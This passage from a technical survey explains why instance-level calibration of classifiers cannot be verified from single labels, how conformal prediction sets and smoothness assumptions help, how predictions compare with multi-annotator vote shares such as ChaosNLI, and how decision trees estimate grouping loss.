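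The same data could also arise in a less extreme case, where each input has a true probability of 0.9 or 0.5, assigned at random with equal odds, instead of a fixed label. Kinds A and B in the running example have the same two probabilities, but there the features identify the kind, so anyone can count the positives within each kind. Here the features don't show which probability an input has.

The argument depends on inputs not repeating, and photographs and long texts almost never repeat exactly. Repeated inputs would make it possible to distinguish the two worlds, because two independent labels for the same input would always agree in the second world but only 58 percent of the time in the first. A model that receives only a patient's sex and age in years has about 200 possible inputs, so a large hospital could check calibration on each one directly.

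### A theorem for numerical outcomes

In *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting*, Zhao, Ma and Ermon prove a version of this argument for regression, where the outcome is a number, such as a crime rate, instead of a class. The forecaster outputs a probability distribution for each input. It is individually calibrated if, for each x, the outcome's position in the predicted distribution, measured from 0 to 1, is uniformly distributed. For example, the outcome must fall below the predicted median half the time and below the predicted 10 percent quantile a tenth of the time. The error at x is the distance between the actual distribution of this position and the uniform one.

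Their Proposition 1 assumes that the forecaster is deterministic, so the same input always gets the same forecast, and that no single input has a positive probability of appearing. The result applies to any test that uses a finite data set and the forecaster to decide whether the forecaster is individually calibrated. If the test returns yes with some positive probability in one population, there is another population where it returns yes with at least that probability, even though the forecaster has an error of at least 1/4 on every input.

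The proof replaces the original population with one in which every input has a fixed outcome, drawn once from that input's original distribution. Averaged over all possible draws, the data have the same distribution as before, so the test returns yes with the same average probability. At least one of the new populations must have a probability of yes at least as high as this average. In that population, each input's outcome always has the same position in its predicted distribution. The distance between the distribution of that position and the uniform distribution is at least 1/4, with the minimum reached when the position is the exact middle.

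The proposition also implies that no learning algorithm can guarantee an individually calibrated forecaster, because such a guarantee could be used to test for individual calibration.

Liu, Cai and Li (2023), in *Distribution-Free Model-Agnostic Regression Calibration via Nonparametric Methods*, object to the measure of error. When outcomes are fixed, even a forecaster that knew them would have an error of at least 1/4, so they consider the measure meaningful only for continuous outcomes. This is a fair criticism of the proof as written, but the conclusion still seems to hold. Zhao and colleagues point out that outcomes with a very small spread would work as well as fixed ones. A forecaster that knew these narrow distributions would have no error, while the forecaster under test would still be off by about 1/4.

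### How precisely can data pin down one probability?

Proposition 1 does not cover classification, but *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (Barber, 2020) proves a limit on confidence intervals for q(x) when labels are binary. An algorithm receives n labeled examples and a new input, and returns an interval that must contain the new input's true probability with, say, 90 percent probability, whatever the population. This requirement is fairly weak because the interval may fail for some inputs as long as it succeeds 90 percent of the time on average.

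Barber proves that, if no single input has a positive probability, such an interval must also contain the new input's *label* at least 90 percent of the time. This is because the true probability equals the label in the second world, so an interval that contains one contains the other. The data look the same in the first world, so the algorithm must return the same kind of interval there. An interval from 0.68 to 0.72 contains neither 0 nor 1, so the algorithm can return it at most 10 percent of the time, even with a billion examples and a true probability of 0.7 everywhere.

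It follows that the intervals must be long. If all inputs have the same true probability, Barber's formula gives these minimum average lengths for 90 percent coverage:

| True probability of every input | Minimum average length |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.90 |
| 0.7 | 0.83 |
| 0.95 | 0.25 |
| 0.99 | 0.05 |

For 0.7, this length is 1 − 0.1/(2 × 0.3) ≈ 0.83. It does not depend on the sample size n, so more data cannot make the intervals shorter than this.

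Barber also constructs intervals that come close to the minimum, but they give a user almost no information. When the true probability is 0.7, the best procedure returns the whole range from 0 to 1 two times out of three. Otherwise it picks a random point and returns everything from there up to 1. This interval contains 0.7 exactly 90 percent of the time, so it is valid in the first world. It is also valid in the second world, where it always contains 1 and contains 0 two-thirds of the time, so its coverage is 0.7 + 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.9.

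The theorem limits what can be guaranteed about an estimate, but the estimate can still be accurate. In the first world, the average of 10,000 labels would be a very good estimate of every input's true probability, although this can't be verified from the data. The problem also applies to medians. *Distribution-Free Conditional Median Inference* (2021) establishes that, without assumptions, finding the median outcome for a given input is as hard as predicting the outcome itself.

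### Prediction sets have the same problem

A classifier can also return a set of labels that should contain the right one with a stated probability. Conformal prediction is a popular way to build such sets. One version scores how poorly each label fits an input, uses held-out examples to find a cutoff that about 90 percent of the correct labels meet, and then, for a new input, includes every label that meets the cutoff. The sets contain the correct label at least 90 percent of the time on average if the new input comes from the same population as the held-out examples.

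This is average coverage, also called marginal coverage. Conditional coverage requires the same probability for each x. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, illustrate the difference with a doctor who gives each patient a range for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure, such as 10 to 15 mmHg. These ranges could have 95 percent average coverage and still be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they are right often enough for older patients.

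Prediction sets that guarantee conditional coverage without assumptions about the data distribution are nearly useless. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, proves that 90 percent conditional coverage requires every label to be in the set at least 90 percent of the time, for almost every input whose individual probability is zero. With ten classes, the sets must therefore contain at least nine labels on average. A procedure that ignores the data does just as well by returning all ten labels 90 percent of the time and an empty set otherwise. Because the data contain no other example of the same input, any of the ten labels could be the only possible one for that input without visibly changing the data, so the set has to allow for each of them. For numerical outcomes, the expected length of the interval is infinite.

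Barber and colleagues then tried a compromise that requires 95 percent coverage in every group that makes up at least 10 percent of the population. A crude way to achieve this is to demand 99.5 percent coverage on average. Errors then affect at most 0.5 percent of the population, so even if they all fell in one group of the minimum size, its error rate would be only 5 percent. However, the prediction sets can be much larger than 95 percent coverage would normally require. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better if it has to meet the requirement for every possible group of that size.

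Exact conditional coverage would also reveal the true probabilities. Kazantsev and colleagues show this by comparing sets with different coverage levels. Suppose the true probabilities for one image are 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for fox, but we see only these sets:

| Set for this image | Exact coverage |
|---|---|
| cat, dog, fox | 1.0 |
| cat, dog | 0.9 |
| cat | 0.7 |

Removing fox lowers the coverage from 1.0 to 0.9, so fox has a true probability of 0.1. Removing dog lowers it to 0.7, so dog has a probability of 0.2, and cat has the remaining 0.7. Repeating this for every image would give q(x) everywhere. Sets with exact coverage on each input are therefore as hard to obtain as instance-level calibration, and Kazantsev and colleagues use sets with average coverage in their own recalibration method.

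### What the data can still show

Data can refute instance-level calibration but cannot confirm it. A classifier that is right for every input passes all marginal checks, so failing one shows that some of its predictions are wrong. If 1,000 inputs receive a prediction of 0.9 and only 700 are positive, 0.9 cannot be right for all of them, because chance would rarely move the count more than about 20 from the expected 900. Grouping inputs by their features can expose errors that the marginal checks miss. In the running example, counting the positives among inputs of kind A would quickly show that 0.7 is too low for them.

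Proposition 1 is consistent with this. It implies that if a test sometimes accepts a forecaster, it will also accept that forecaster in some population where the forecaster is wrong. The test can still reject many bad forecasters.

Data can also show which of two classifiers has the smaller error in its individual probabilities, because the irreducible loss cancels out of the difference between their expected Brier scores. In both worlds, a classifier that always outputs 0.8 has an expected Brier score of 0.22, and one that always outputs 0.7 has a score of 0.21, so the second classifier is better by 0.01. The mean squared error of the second classifier's individual probabilities remains unknown, because it is 0 in the first world and 0.21 in the second.

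Guarantees are also possible for large groups chosen before anyone looks at the labels. In a group with 1,000 labeled members, the observed frequency of positives is usually within about three percentage points of the true frequency. This holds in both worlds because it concerns only the group's average. The guarantee cannot extend to every conceivable group. In the second world, a prediction of 0.7 is too low for every input labeled 1. These inputs make up about 70 percent of the population, but nobody could identify this group from a sample. Zhao and colleagues prove similarly that, in regression, no test can confirm calibration in all large groups, even if "large" means just under half the population.

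The choice of groups therefore matters more than their size. Barber and colleagues give a method for building prediction sets that have the right coverage in every group in a chosen collection, such as men under 25 or patients similar to a given one. The prediction sets can be reasonably small if the collection is simple enough relative to the number of examples. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) describes another partial workaround, which weights the inputs instead of grouping them and requires the right coverage under a given weighting.

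### Assuming that similar inputs have similar probabilities

In the second world, two nearly identical inputs can have true probabilities of 0 and 1. This is implausible for many real problems. For example, a patient's risk of heart disease probably changes little if their blood pressure rises by one point. If we assume that q(x) changes gradually with x, we can use labels from similar inputs in place of the repeated labels we lack.

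A common form of this assumption is that the function is Lipschitz, meaning its value changes by at most a constant L times the distance between two inputs. Liu and colleagues use it to estimate quantiles in regression. They take the quantile of the outcomes of all labeled examples within a distance h of the new input. Increasing h brings in less similar examples, which adds a squared error of roughly h², but it also reduces the squared error due to chance, which is roughly 1/(nh^d), where n is the number of labeled examples and d is the number of features. The number of neighbors is roughly proportional to nh^d because the volume of a ball of radius h in d dimensions is proportional to h^d. Setting the two errors equal gives h = n^(−1/(d+2)) and a total squared error of about n^(−2/(d+2)).

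Liu and colleagues prove this rate, apart from logarithmic factors, and also prove that no method can improve on it for all populations that meet the assumption. The same rate applies to the true probability of a binary label. The next table takes the error rates that Barber lists for binary labels and converts them into the factor by which the data must grow to halve the typical error in q(x):

| Assumption about q(x) | Typical error | 2 features | 10 features | 20 features |
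|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes gradually (Lipschitz) | n^(−1/(d+2)) | 16 | 4,096 | about 4 million |
| Its slope changes gradually too | n^(−2/(d+4)) | 8 | 128 | 4,096 |
| Follows a logistic model | √(d/n) | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The weakest assumption soon becomes useless as the number of features grows, and even a small photograph has thousands of pixels. Stronger assumptions need far less data but are more likely to be false.

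Liu and colleagues show that if the outcome depends on x only through a summary with d₀ features, then d₀, which can be much smaller than d, replaces d in the rate. They also fit an ordinary regression model first and apply their method to its errors, which often vary more smoothly than the outcomes. In tests on medical spending data, they reduced the features to 30 dimensions and usually obtained smaller calibration errors than the competing methods. However, these errors were averaged over the test set or subgroups, so they can't confirm that the method was accurate for individual patients.

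In general, we cannot tell from the data whether the assumption holds. The true probability is constant in the first world and jumps between neighbors in the second, yet both worlds produce the same data. The assumption therefore has to come from knowledge of the subject. Liu and colleagues note that without such an assumption, the error of any estimator can shrink arbitrarily slowly, even if the labels contain no noise.

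They also argue that the impossibility results for prediction sets require too strong a guarantee, one that holds at almost every input from a finite sample, and that average error is a more practical target. But Barber's intervals only had to be correct on average over inputs, and they still could not be short, so the positive result depends on the smoothness assumption.

### Randomized forecasts

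Zhao and colleagues propose a way around their own impossibility result that does not need smoothness. For each prediction, their forecaster draws a random number r between 0 and 1 and uses it, together with x, to choose a predicted distribution. The forecaster is individually calibrated if, for each x, the outcome's position in the predicted distribution is uniform when the probability includes the random draw of r.

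This version can be checked with one label per input. The forecaster has to place its distribution so that the outcome y falls at the r quantile, which is the 20 percent quantile if r is 0.2. The single outcome of a held-out example shows how close the forecaster came, and if it comes close for most examples, it is approximately individually calibrated.

A randomized forecaster can be calibrated on a single input even if each of its forecasts is wrong. Suppose a patient's blood pressure will fall by exactly 12 mmHg. A deterministic forecaster that always predicts a median of 10 is too low every time. A randomized one could predict 10 half the time and 14 the other half, so that the outcome is above the predicted median as often as below it. The errors cancel over repeated forecasts for the same patient instead of over different patients. Averaging the forecasts into a single stable prediction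 removes this calibration.

A randomized forecaster can be calibrated but useless. Zhao and colleagues construct one that ignores x and outputs an extremely wide bell curve, shifted at random so that any plausible outcome falls close to position r. They therefore add a second training objective that rewards sharp forecasts. On crime rate data from US communities, giving more weight to calibration reduced the error in the worst-calibrated groups but made the forecasts less sharp. The method works best when x nearly determines the outcome, because forecasts must be very wide to remain calibrated if outcomes vary a lot for the same x.

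Liu and colleagues point out that the combined objective does not prevent overfitting, since a flexible enough model could minimize it by concentrating each forecast on the training outcome. Held-out examples would reveal this overfitting, but training is not guaranteed to find a better model. Zhao and colleagues leave classification as an open problem, because their method relies on an outcome's position in a predicted distribution, and class labels such as cat, dog and fox have no natural order.

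## What can be measured when many people label the same input?

When many people label the same input, the shares of votes for each label directly estimate the true conditional probabilities q(x), provided that Y means the label a randomly chosen annotator would give. The vector q(x) is then the human judgement distribution, the share of the whole annotator population that would choose each label. If 70 of 100 annotators call a comment offensive, we can compare a classifier's predicted probability with 0.7 for that comment alone, which a single label would not allow.

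Baan and colleagues proposed this comparison in 2022 and tested it on natural language inference. In this task, people read a context and a statement and decide whether the statement is definitely correct (entailment), definitely incorrect (contradiction) or neither (neutral). Annotators often disagree. In one example, the context describes an elderly woman making a design on a loom, and the statement is that she is sewing. Of 100 annotators, 35 chose entailment, 31 neutral and 34 contradiction.

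### A perfect classifier that fails the ECE

Researchers usually reduce annotators' votes to the majority label and compute the expected calibration error (ECE) against it. Suppose that for each input in a group, 62 percent of annotators choose entailment and 25 and 13 percent choose the other two labels, and a classifier outputs exactly (0.62, 0.25, 0.13). Its predicted label always matches the majority, so its accuracy is 100 percent while its confidence is 62 percent. The ECE is therefore 0.38, even though the classifier's probabilities match the vote shares exactly.

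Baan and colleagues use the term "oracle" for a classifier that always outputs the vote shares. Its accuracy against majority labels is 1, so its ECE equals 1 minus its average confidence and rises as people disagree more. It also fails classwise and multi-class calibration. A classifier that always gives the majority label probability 1 has an ECE of zero. Ni, Fan and colleagues point out in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) that such a classifier would completely hide the disagreement on an input where people split 60 to 40.

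The oracle fails because the ECE scores it against the majority label, not because the ECE groups inputs. If we scored each prediction against the vote of one randomly chosen annotator, the oracle's top label would match that vote 62 percent of the time at confidence 0.62, and its ECE would be zero. But errors on different inputs could still cancel, as with any marginal measure. Baan and colleagues therefore compare the prediction with the votes on each input separately.

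### Three ways to compare a prediction with the votes

Let q̂(x) be the observed vote shares for input x. Baan and colleagues define three measures:

- The entropy error is EntCE(x) = H(f(x)) − H(q̂(x)). The entropy H(p) = −Σ p_k log p_k is zero when one label has all the probability and highest when all labels are equally likely. A negative error means that the classifier is more certain than the annotators.
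- The ranking score, RankCS, is the share of inputs for which the classifier puts the labels in the same order as the votes do.
- The distribution error is DistCE(x) = ½ Σ |f_k(x) − q̂_k(x)|, summed over the labels. It equals the largest error in the probability of any label or set of labels.

Suppose 60 of 100 annotators choose entailment, 30 neutral and 10 contradiction. The table compares three possible predictions, using natural logarithms for the entropy:

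| Prediction | Entropy error | Same ranking as votes | Distribution error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) | 0 | no | 0.30 |
| (0.8, 0.15, 0.05) | −0.29 | yes | 0.20 |
| (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | 0 | yes | 0 |

The first prediction swaps the probabilities of two labels, which the entropy error does not detect because entropy does not depend on which label has which probability. The second puts the labels in the right order but is overconfident, which the ranking does not detect. The distribution error is zero only if every probability in the vector matches.

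### The ChaosNLI experiment

Baan and colleagues used ChaosNLI, a 2020 dataset by Nie and colleagues with 100 votes on each of its 4,645 items. Nie and colleagues chose items on which at most three of five earlier annotators had agreed, so disagreement is more common in ChaosNLI than in ordinary text. Baan and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, on SNLI, an older single-label dataset, and tested it on the roughly 1,500 ChaosNLI items that came from SNLI.

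| | RoBERTa | RoBERTa with temperature scaling | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against majority | 0.74 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| ECE against majority | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Ranking score | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Mean absolute entropy error | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Mean distribution error | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0 |

The oracle had the worst ECE of the three, at 0.25, which implies that the majority label received 75 percent of the votes on average.

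Temperature scaling removed most of RoBERTa's ECE but little of its distribution error. The temperature, 2.0, was chosen on the test items, so the ECE of 0.03 is a best case. Scaling reduced the number of inputs with very large errors, but it left fewer inputs almost exactly right. A temperature of 2 halves all the logits, which pulls every prediction toward equal probabilities, including those that were already correct. If annotators split 98, 1 and 1, an exact prediction of (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) becomes about (0.83, 0.08, 0.08), and its distribution error rises from 0 to 0.15. In one training run, the average entropy error went from −0.26 to 0.12, so the model changed from too certain to too uncertain.

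To find out how small the errors could realistically be, Baan and colleagues built two "classifiers" from human votes. For each item, they drew 20 of the 100 votes and used each label's share as the prediction. The total variation distance between the two classifiers' histograms of distribution errors across items was only 0.02. RoBERTa's histogram was 0.50 from the first classifier's before temperature scaling and 0.45 after, because RoBERTa made many more large errors.

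This comparison slightly favors the human votes because the 20 votes are among the 100 used for scoring. Twenty new votes would typically differ from the 100 by about a fifth more, too little to explain such a gap.

### How much of the error is sampling noise?

Vote shares only estimate the true shares. If the true share of a label is q and n annotators vote independently, the standard error of the observed share is √(q(1 − q)/n). The table gives this standard error for q = 0.7, and the average distribution error of a perfect classifier when the true shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

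| Votes per input | Standard error of a share of 0.7 | Mean distribution error of a perfect classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The oracle in the experiment had no error only because it copied the votes used to score it. A classifier that predicted the true shares would have had an error of around 0.05, still far below RoBERTa's 0.22. But with five votes per input, a distribution error of 0.2 on a single input is no evidence against a classifier.

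Halving the noise on a single input takes four times as many votes. Estimating the average error over many inputs is much cheaper if we square the differences. For one label, the expected squared difference between the prediction f and the observed share is

(f − q)² + q(1 − q)/n.

The last term is noise. We can estimate it without bias as q̂(1 − q̂)/(n − 1), and subtracting it leaves an estimate of the squared error in the individual probability. The estimate for one input is very rough, but the average over thousands of inputs can be precise.

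Two votes per input are enough for this. With one vote, the formula for the noise becomes 0/0, which is the one-label limit again.

### Is the distribution error a proper scoring rule?

If we know q(x), the distribution error is smallest when f(x) = q(x). But when we compute it against observed votes, it rewards exaggerated predictions, as the absolute difference between a prediction and an outcome does. It is therefore a proper scoring rule only in a limited sense, though Baan and colleagues list this property as an advantage.

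Suppose the outcome is a single vote for label y. The distance between the prediction and this vote is 1 − f_y, so its expected value is 1 − Σ q_k f_k. If the true shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, predicting them gives an expected distance of 0.54, while predicting (1, 0, 0) gives 0.40. The expected distance is always smallest when all the probability goes to the most common label. Brehmer and Gneiting (2018), in *Properization*, find the same for two classes, where the best prediction is 0 or 1.

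More votes shrink this problem. With two classes, the prediction with the lowest expected absolute error is the median of the vote shares that could occur. For a true share of 0.7 and five votes, the median is 0.8, so predicting 0.8 gives a slightly lower expected error (0.167) than predicting 0.7 (0.173). With 20 or 100 votes, the median is 0.7. The Brier score against vote shares avoids the problem because expected squared distance is smallest at the mean, which is the true share q(x) for any number of votes. A simulation in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (2024) shows that the distance behind the log-loss is also smallest at the mean, while absolute distance is not.

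Few datasets have 100 votes per item, so the choice of measure matters. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition to predict how annotators disagree. One dataset contains 18,778 short online exchanges in nine languages, and about five people judged whether each reply was ironic. The score was the Manhattan distance, which is twice the distribution error. The best system scored 0.422, and a baseline that predicted the training data's most frequent distribution for every item scored 0.518. On items with five votes and a true share of 0.7, even a system that predicted the true share exactly would score about 0.35 on average, so the best system may have been closer to the limit than its score suggests. A team that tied for first place had trained its model to minimize absolute distance, which favors the median share over the true one.

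### Newer models and human votes

Later studies confirm that the ECE can rank classifiers in the wrong order when people disagree. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, trained DeBERTa, a small language model, on 2,179 ChaosNLI items and tested it on 467 others. Some versions learned from majority labels and others from the full vote shares:

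| Training labels | Accuracy | ECE against majority | Brier score against votes | Correlation with human entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0.769 | 0.036 | 0.118 | 0.487 |
| Majority, then temperature scaling | 0.769 | 0.038 | 0.113 | 0.491 |
| Vote shares | 0.778 | 0.098 | 0.079 | 0.643 |

Training on vote shares gave the worst ECE but the best match with the votes. The last column shows whether the model was more uncertain on items where people disagreed more, and temperature scaling barely changed this measure. To check that the model had not just learned the habits of particular annotators, Kohli also trained on 80 annotators' votes per item and tested against the other 20. The correlation was 0.577, compared with 0.425 for training on majority labels.

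*LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that prompted language models matched human votes less well than a fine-tuned model did. GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two open models with 8 billion parameters each labeled 2,000 Reddit comments 40 times, choosing among 28 emotion labels. The shares of a model's answers served as its prediction for each comment. The difference between predictions and human votes was measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. The four models' averages ranged from 0.45 to 0.59, compared with 0.30 for a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on the same kind of data. Recalibrating each emotion separately with isotonic regression reduced the divergence by 12 to 14 percent for three of the prompted models and increased it for the fourth.

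These divergences include a lot of sampling noise, because each comment had only three to five human labels. If people were equally split among five emotions, three votes could cover at most three of them, and even a model that predicted the split exactly would have a divergence of at least 0.24. But all the models were compared with the same votes, so noise is unlikely to explain why the fine-tuned model did so much better.

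Ni and colleagues instead prompted models to estimate the share of annotators who would give a positive label. They tested models with 8 to 671 billion parameters on five datasets covering hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot answers. For each dataset, they selected 200 items on which the minority made up between a third and a half of the votes. Averaged over model sizes, the estimates were off by 0.19 to 0.29, depending on the dataset and prompting method. Answering 0.5 every time would never have been off by more than 0.17. The models were not told that the items had been selected for disagreement, but such large errors suggest that their estimates were often far from 0.5. A small fine-tuned model, ModernBERT, beat the best prompted result on four of the five datasets.

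Ni and colleagues found that models trained to reason on problems with checkable answers predicted human disagreement better than comparable models in only 18 percent of matched comparisons on these divisive items. *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Chen, Hull and colleagues, 2026) compared seven such models' answers to ChaosNLI items before and after the models wrote out their reasoning. Divergence from human votes fell in 19 of 21 combinations of model and dataset, though usually only slightly. The two findings are compatible, because this kind of training could make a model worse at predicting disagreement even if writing out its reasoning then helps a little.

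Chen and colleagues also gave models reasoning that other models had written. On one of the three datasets, the reasoning text accounted for 99 percent of the variation in accuracy but 9 percent of the variation in divergence. Most of the remaining variation in divergence depended on which model gave the answer. The reasoning thus largely determined which label the model ranked first, but had little effect on how closely its probabilities matched the votes.

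Image classifiers show a similar mismatch. Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, tested eight of them on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs with about 51 votes each, and on a set of facial expressions with up to 10 votes per image. Correlations between model uncertainty and human disagreement ranged from 0.24 to 0.55. On half of the CIFAR-10H images, all eight models chose the same label while the annotators were not unanimous. That half could include many clear images, because one dissenting vote was enough to count as disagreement. If each annotator had a 1 percent chance of clicking the wrong label, about 40 percent of perfectly clear images would have at least one dissenting vote.

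### What do the votes represent?

Collecting more votes does not remove the effect of careless ones. If 10 percent of the votes on ChaosNLI were random clicks, an item on which all careful readers agreed would still show a split of about 93, 3 and 3 percent. Baan and colleagues reply that ChaosNLI had strict quality control, but they accept that separating noise from real disagreement is an important challenge. One approach is to ask annotators for their reasons, since a label that nobody can defend afterwards is probably a mistake. Leonardelli and colleagues describe VariErr, a dataset of 500 items for which four annotators explained their labels and then judged whether each label and explanation was valid.

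Combining votes can also hide differences between groups of annotators. If 90 percent of one group and 50 percent of another, equally large group find a comment offensive, the combined vote share of 0.7 is wrong for both groups, as it was for kinds A and B. Baan and colleagues acknowledge that using a single distribution for all annotators is a simplification. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026), which studies ratings of cyberbullying, raises the question of whether a model that matches the overall votes represents all demographic groups equally well.

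One option is to predict each annotator's vote separately, as the three best systems in the competition did before combining the votes into a distribution. But individual votes are hard to predict. On the irony dataset, the best system got 28.9 percent of them wrong, compared with 31.6 percent for always predicting the most frequent label. All annotators in the test data had also appeared in the training data, so the competition did not show how well the systems would work for new annotators.

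A more practical objection is that collecting many votes is expensive, since 100 votes on each of 1,000 items means 100,000 judgements. Baan and colleagues suggest collecting many votes for at least a small test set. Training may need far fewer. Kohli found that three votes per item gave 81 percent of the reduction in divergence from the human distribution that 100 votes gave, and ten votes gave 91 percent. Learning which items divide people took more votes. Three votes gave 51 percent of the improvement, and twenty gave 89 percent. These figures may understate how many votes are needed, because Kohli used all 100 votes per item to decide when to stop training.

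Finally, matching human opinion is not always the goal. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) objects that predicting a split vote does not explain why readers interpret a sentence differently. An even split could mean that the sentence has two clear readings or that everyone was guessing, and a user might want to know which. When the question is whether a comment is offensive, the distribution of opinions may still be the best available target. But if annotators judge from a photograph whether a mole is cancerous, a biopsy can show that most of them were wrong, and a classifier that matched their votes perfectly would be wrong too.

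## How can errors that cancel out on average be found?

With one label per input, we can find errors that cancel on average by pooling similar inputs and checking whether their predictions are consistently too high or too low. The residual is the label (1 or 0) minus the prediction. In the running example, kinds A and B have true probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, and the classifier gives both 0.7. A single residual is either 0.3 or −0.7, and we can learn little about an input from it. But the average residual of 100 inputs of kind A will be close to 0.2, give or take 0.03, and the average for kind B will be close to −0.2. If we pool the two kinds in equal numbers, the average is close to zero and we miss both errors. Whether we find the errors therefore depends on which inputs we treat as similar.

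### Checking one variable at a time

The simplest approach is to group inputs by a variable that someone already suspects is related to the errors, such as age. *Variable-Based Calibration for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Kelly and Smyth, 2022) uses the ECE formula but bins inputs by such a variable instead of by confidence. In the running example, binning by kind gives an error of 0.2, while the ECE is zero.

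A neural network trained to predict cardiovascular disease from patient records had an expected calibration error (ECE) of only 0.74 percent after recalibration, but its calibration error by age was 2.04 percent. The network was underconfident by five percentage points or more for younger patients and overconfident for older ones.

The gap was larger for a network that predicted from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000. Before recalibration, the ECE and the error by age were both 20.67 percent. They matched because the network was overconfident at every age and every confidence level. When all the gaps have the same sign, their weighted sum is average confidence minus accuracy, however the inputs are grouped. Recalibration based on the prediction alone lowered the ECE to 1.65 percent, but the error by age was still 9.59 percent. The network was overconfident for people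 between 35 and 65 and underconfident for those outside that range. Recalibrating separately within age groups reduced the error by age to 2.11 percent and left the ECE about the same.

Kelly and Smyth prove that a classifier with an ECE of zero can have an error by variable of 0.25 with two classes and nearly 0.5 with many. The error can reach about 0.5 even with two classes. Suppose half the population is under 50, and a classifier gives everyone a probability just above 0.5 of being positive. If everyone under 50 is positive and everyone else is negative, the ECE is almost zero, but the error by age is about 0.5. Conversely, a classifier's average confidence can match its accuracy at every age while its high confidences are too high and its low ones too low. The error by age is then zero but the ECE is not, so a check by age complements the ECE but cannot replace it.

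Language models have the same problem. Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024), in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, asked Mistral-7B, a small language model, for the birth dates of 5,000 people. They measured its confidence by how consistently it answered the same question. Overall, this confidence was close to the share of correct answers. Calibration was satisfactory for American and French people but very poor for almost all Indian and Chinese people.

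These checks can find only errors that line up with a variable someone thought to examine.

### Letting a decision tree choose the groups

Perez-Lebel and colleagues use the data to choose the groups. Their method estimates a lower bound on the grouping loss, which is the variance of the true probability among inputs with the same prediction. It has four steps:

1. Sort the labeled test inputs into bins by prediction, and divide the inputs in each bin into two halves.
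2. On the first half, fit a decision tree that splits the bin into regions whose label frequencies differ as much as possible. For a neural network, the tree uses the features in the network's second-to-last layer.
3. On the second half, compute the frequency of positives in each region, and then the variance of these frequencies around the frequency for the whole bin.
4. Subtract the parts of this variance that come from chance and from binning.

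The tree is built on one half of the data and tested on the other because it splits where the labels differ, and some of those differences are due to chance. The chance differences in the first half don't carry over to the labels in the second.

Even with fresh labels, frequencies in small regions vary by chance. Suppose every input in a bin has a true probability of 0.7, so there is no real variation to find, and the tree creates regions with 30 inputs each. The observed frequencies will still have a variance of about 0.21/30 = 0.007. The method estimates this chance variance from each region's frequency and size and subtracts it, much as one can correct for a limited number of votes per input.

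The correction for binning is needed because predictions within a bin differ slightly. If a bin runs from 0.60 to 0.67 and the classifier is good, inputs at the top of the bin are positive more often than those at the bottom. A tree could pick up this difference, but the difference isn't grouping loss, because those inputs have different predictions. Perez-Lebel and colleagues fit a smooth curve of frequency against prediction and subtract the curve's variance within each bin.

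The result is a lower bound because the variance of the true probability in a bin has two parts:

total variance = variance between regions + average variance within regions.

The method measures only the first part, and the second cannot be negative. In the running example, suppose the tree finds a split that puts 80 percent of A and 20 percent of B on one side, and the rest on the other. The frequency of positives is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82 on the first side and 0.58 on the second. Both are 0.12 from the average of 0.7, so the method finds a grouping loss of 0.12² = 0.0144. The true value is 0.04, and the missing 0.0256 is the variance within the two sides. The method would find the full 0.04 if the split separated A from B perfectly, and 0 if the split were unrelated to whether a case is A or B.

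This guarantee applies to the exact frequencies, but an estimate from a finite sample can exceed the true grouping loss, or fall below zero after the corrections.

### Early results on images and text

Perez-Lebel and colleagues were the first to measure grouping loss in pretrained neural networks. They took 15 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and tested them on ImageNet-R, which contains 30,000 images of paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of the same kinds of objects. The estimated lower bounds on grouping loss ranged from 0.003 to 0.036, and isotonic regression changed none of them by more than 0.003.

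Accuracy did not determine the lower bound. The networks ViT B-16 and ConvNeXt Tiny classified 30.1 and 29.0 percent of the images correctly, but the lower bound for ViT B-16 was only about half as high. When the researchers looked at the images, the regions seemed to reflect how realistic an image was or what kind of rendition it was.

They also tested larger networks and other image sets. The results for ConvNeXt Large show how much the test images matter:

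| Test images | Accuracy | Calibration loss | Lower bound on grouping loss | Lower bound after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings, toys and other renditions | 34.8% | 0.029 | 0.055 | 0.060 |
| Photographs with added snow | 43.8% | 0.002 | 0.030 | 0.031 |
| Photographs with one of 19 random distortions | 40.1% | 0.002 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 84.1% | 0.015 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

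On images with added snow, the network had almost no calibration loss but a substantial grouping loss, so someone who checked only calibration would have missed most of the error. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, no network had an estimated grouping loss above 0.003.

The same contrast appeared in BART, a 2019 language model. After training on questions about five topics, it judged whether a question belonged to a given topic. The estimated lower bound was zero on new questions about those five topics and 0.015 on questions about five others. Both experiments suggest that hidden errors are larger when the test data differ from the training data. However, a low estimate on familiar data could also mean that the tree failed to find the right regions.

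### Averaging over a neighborhood

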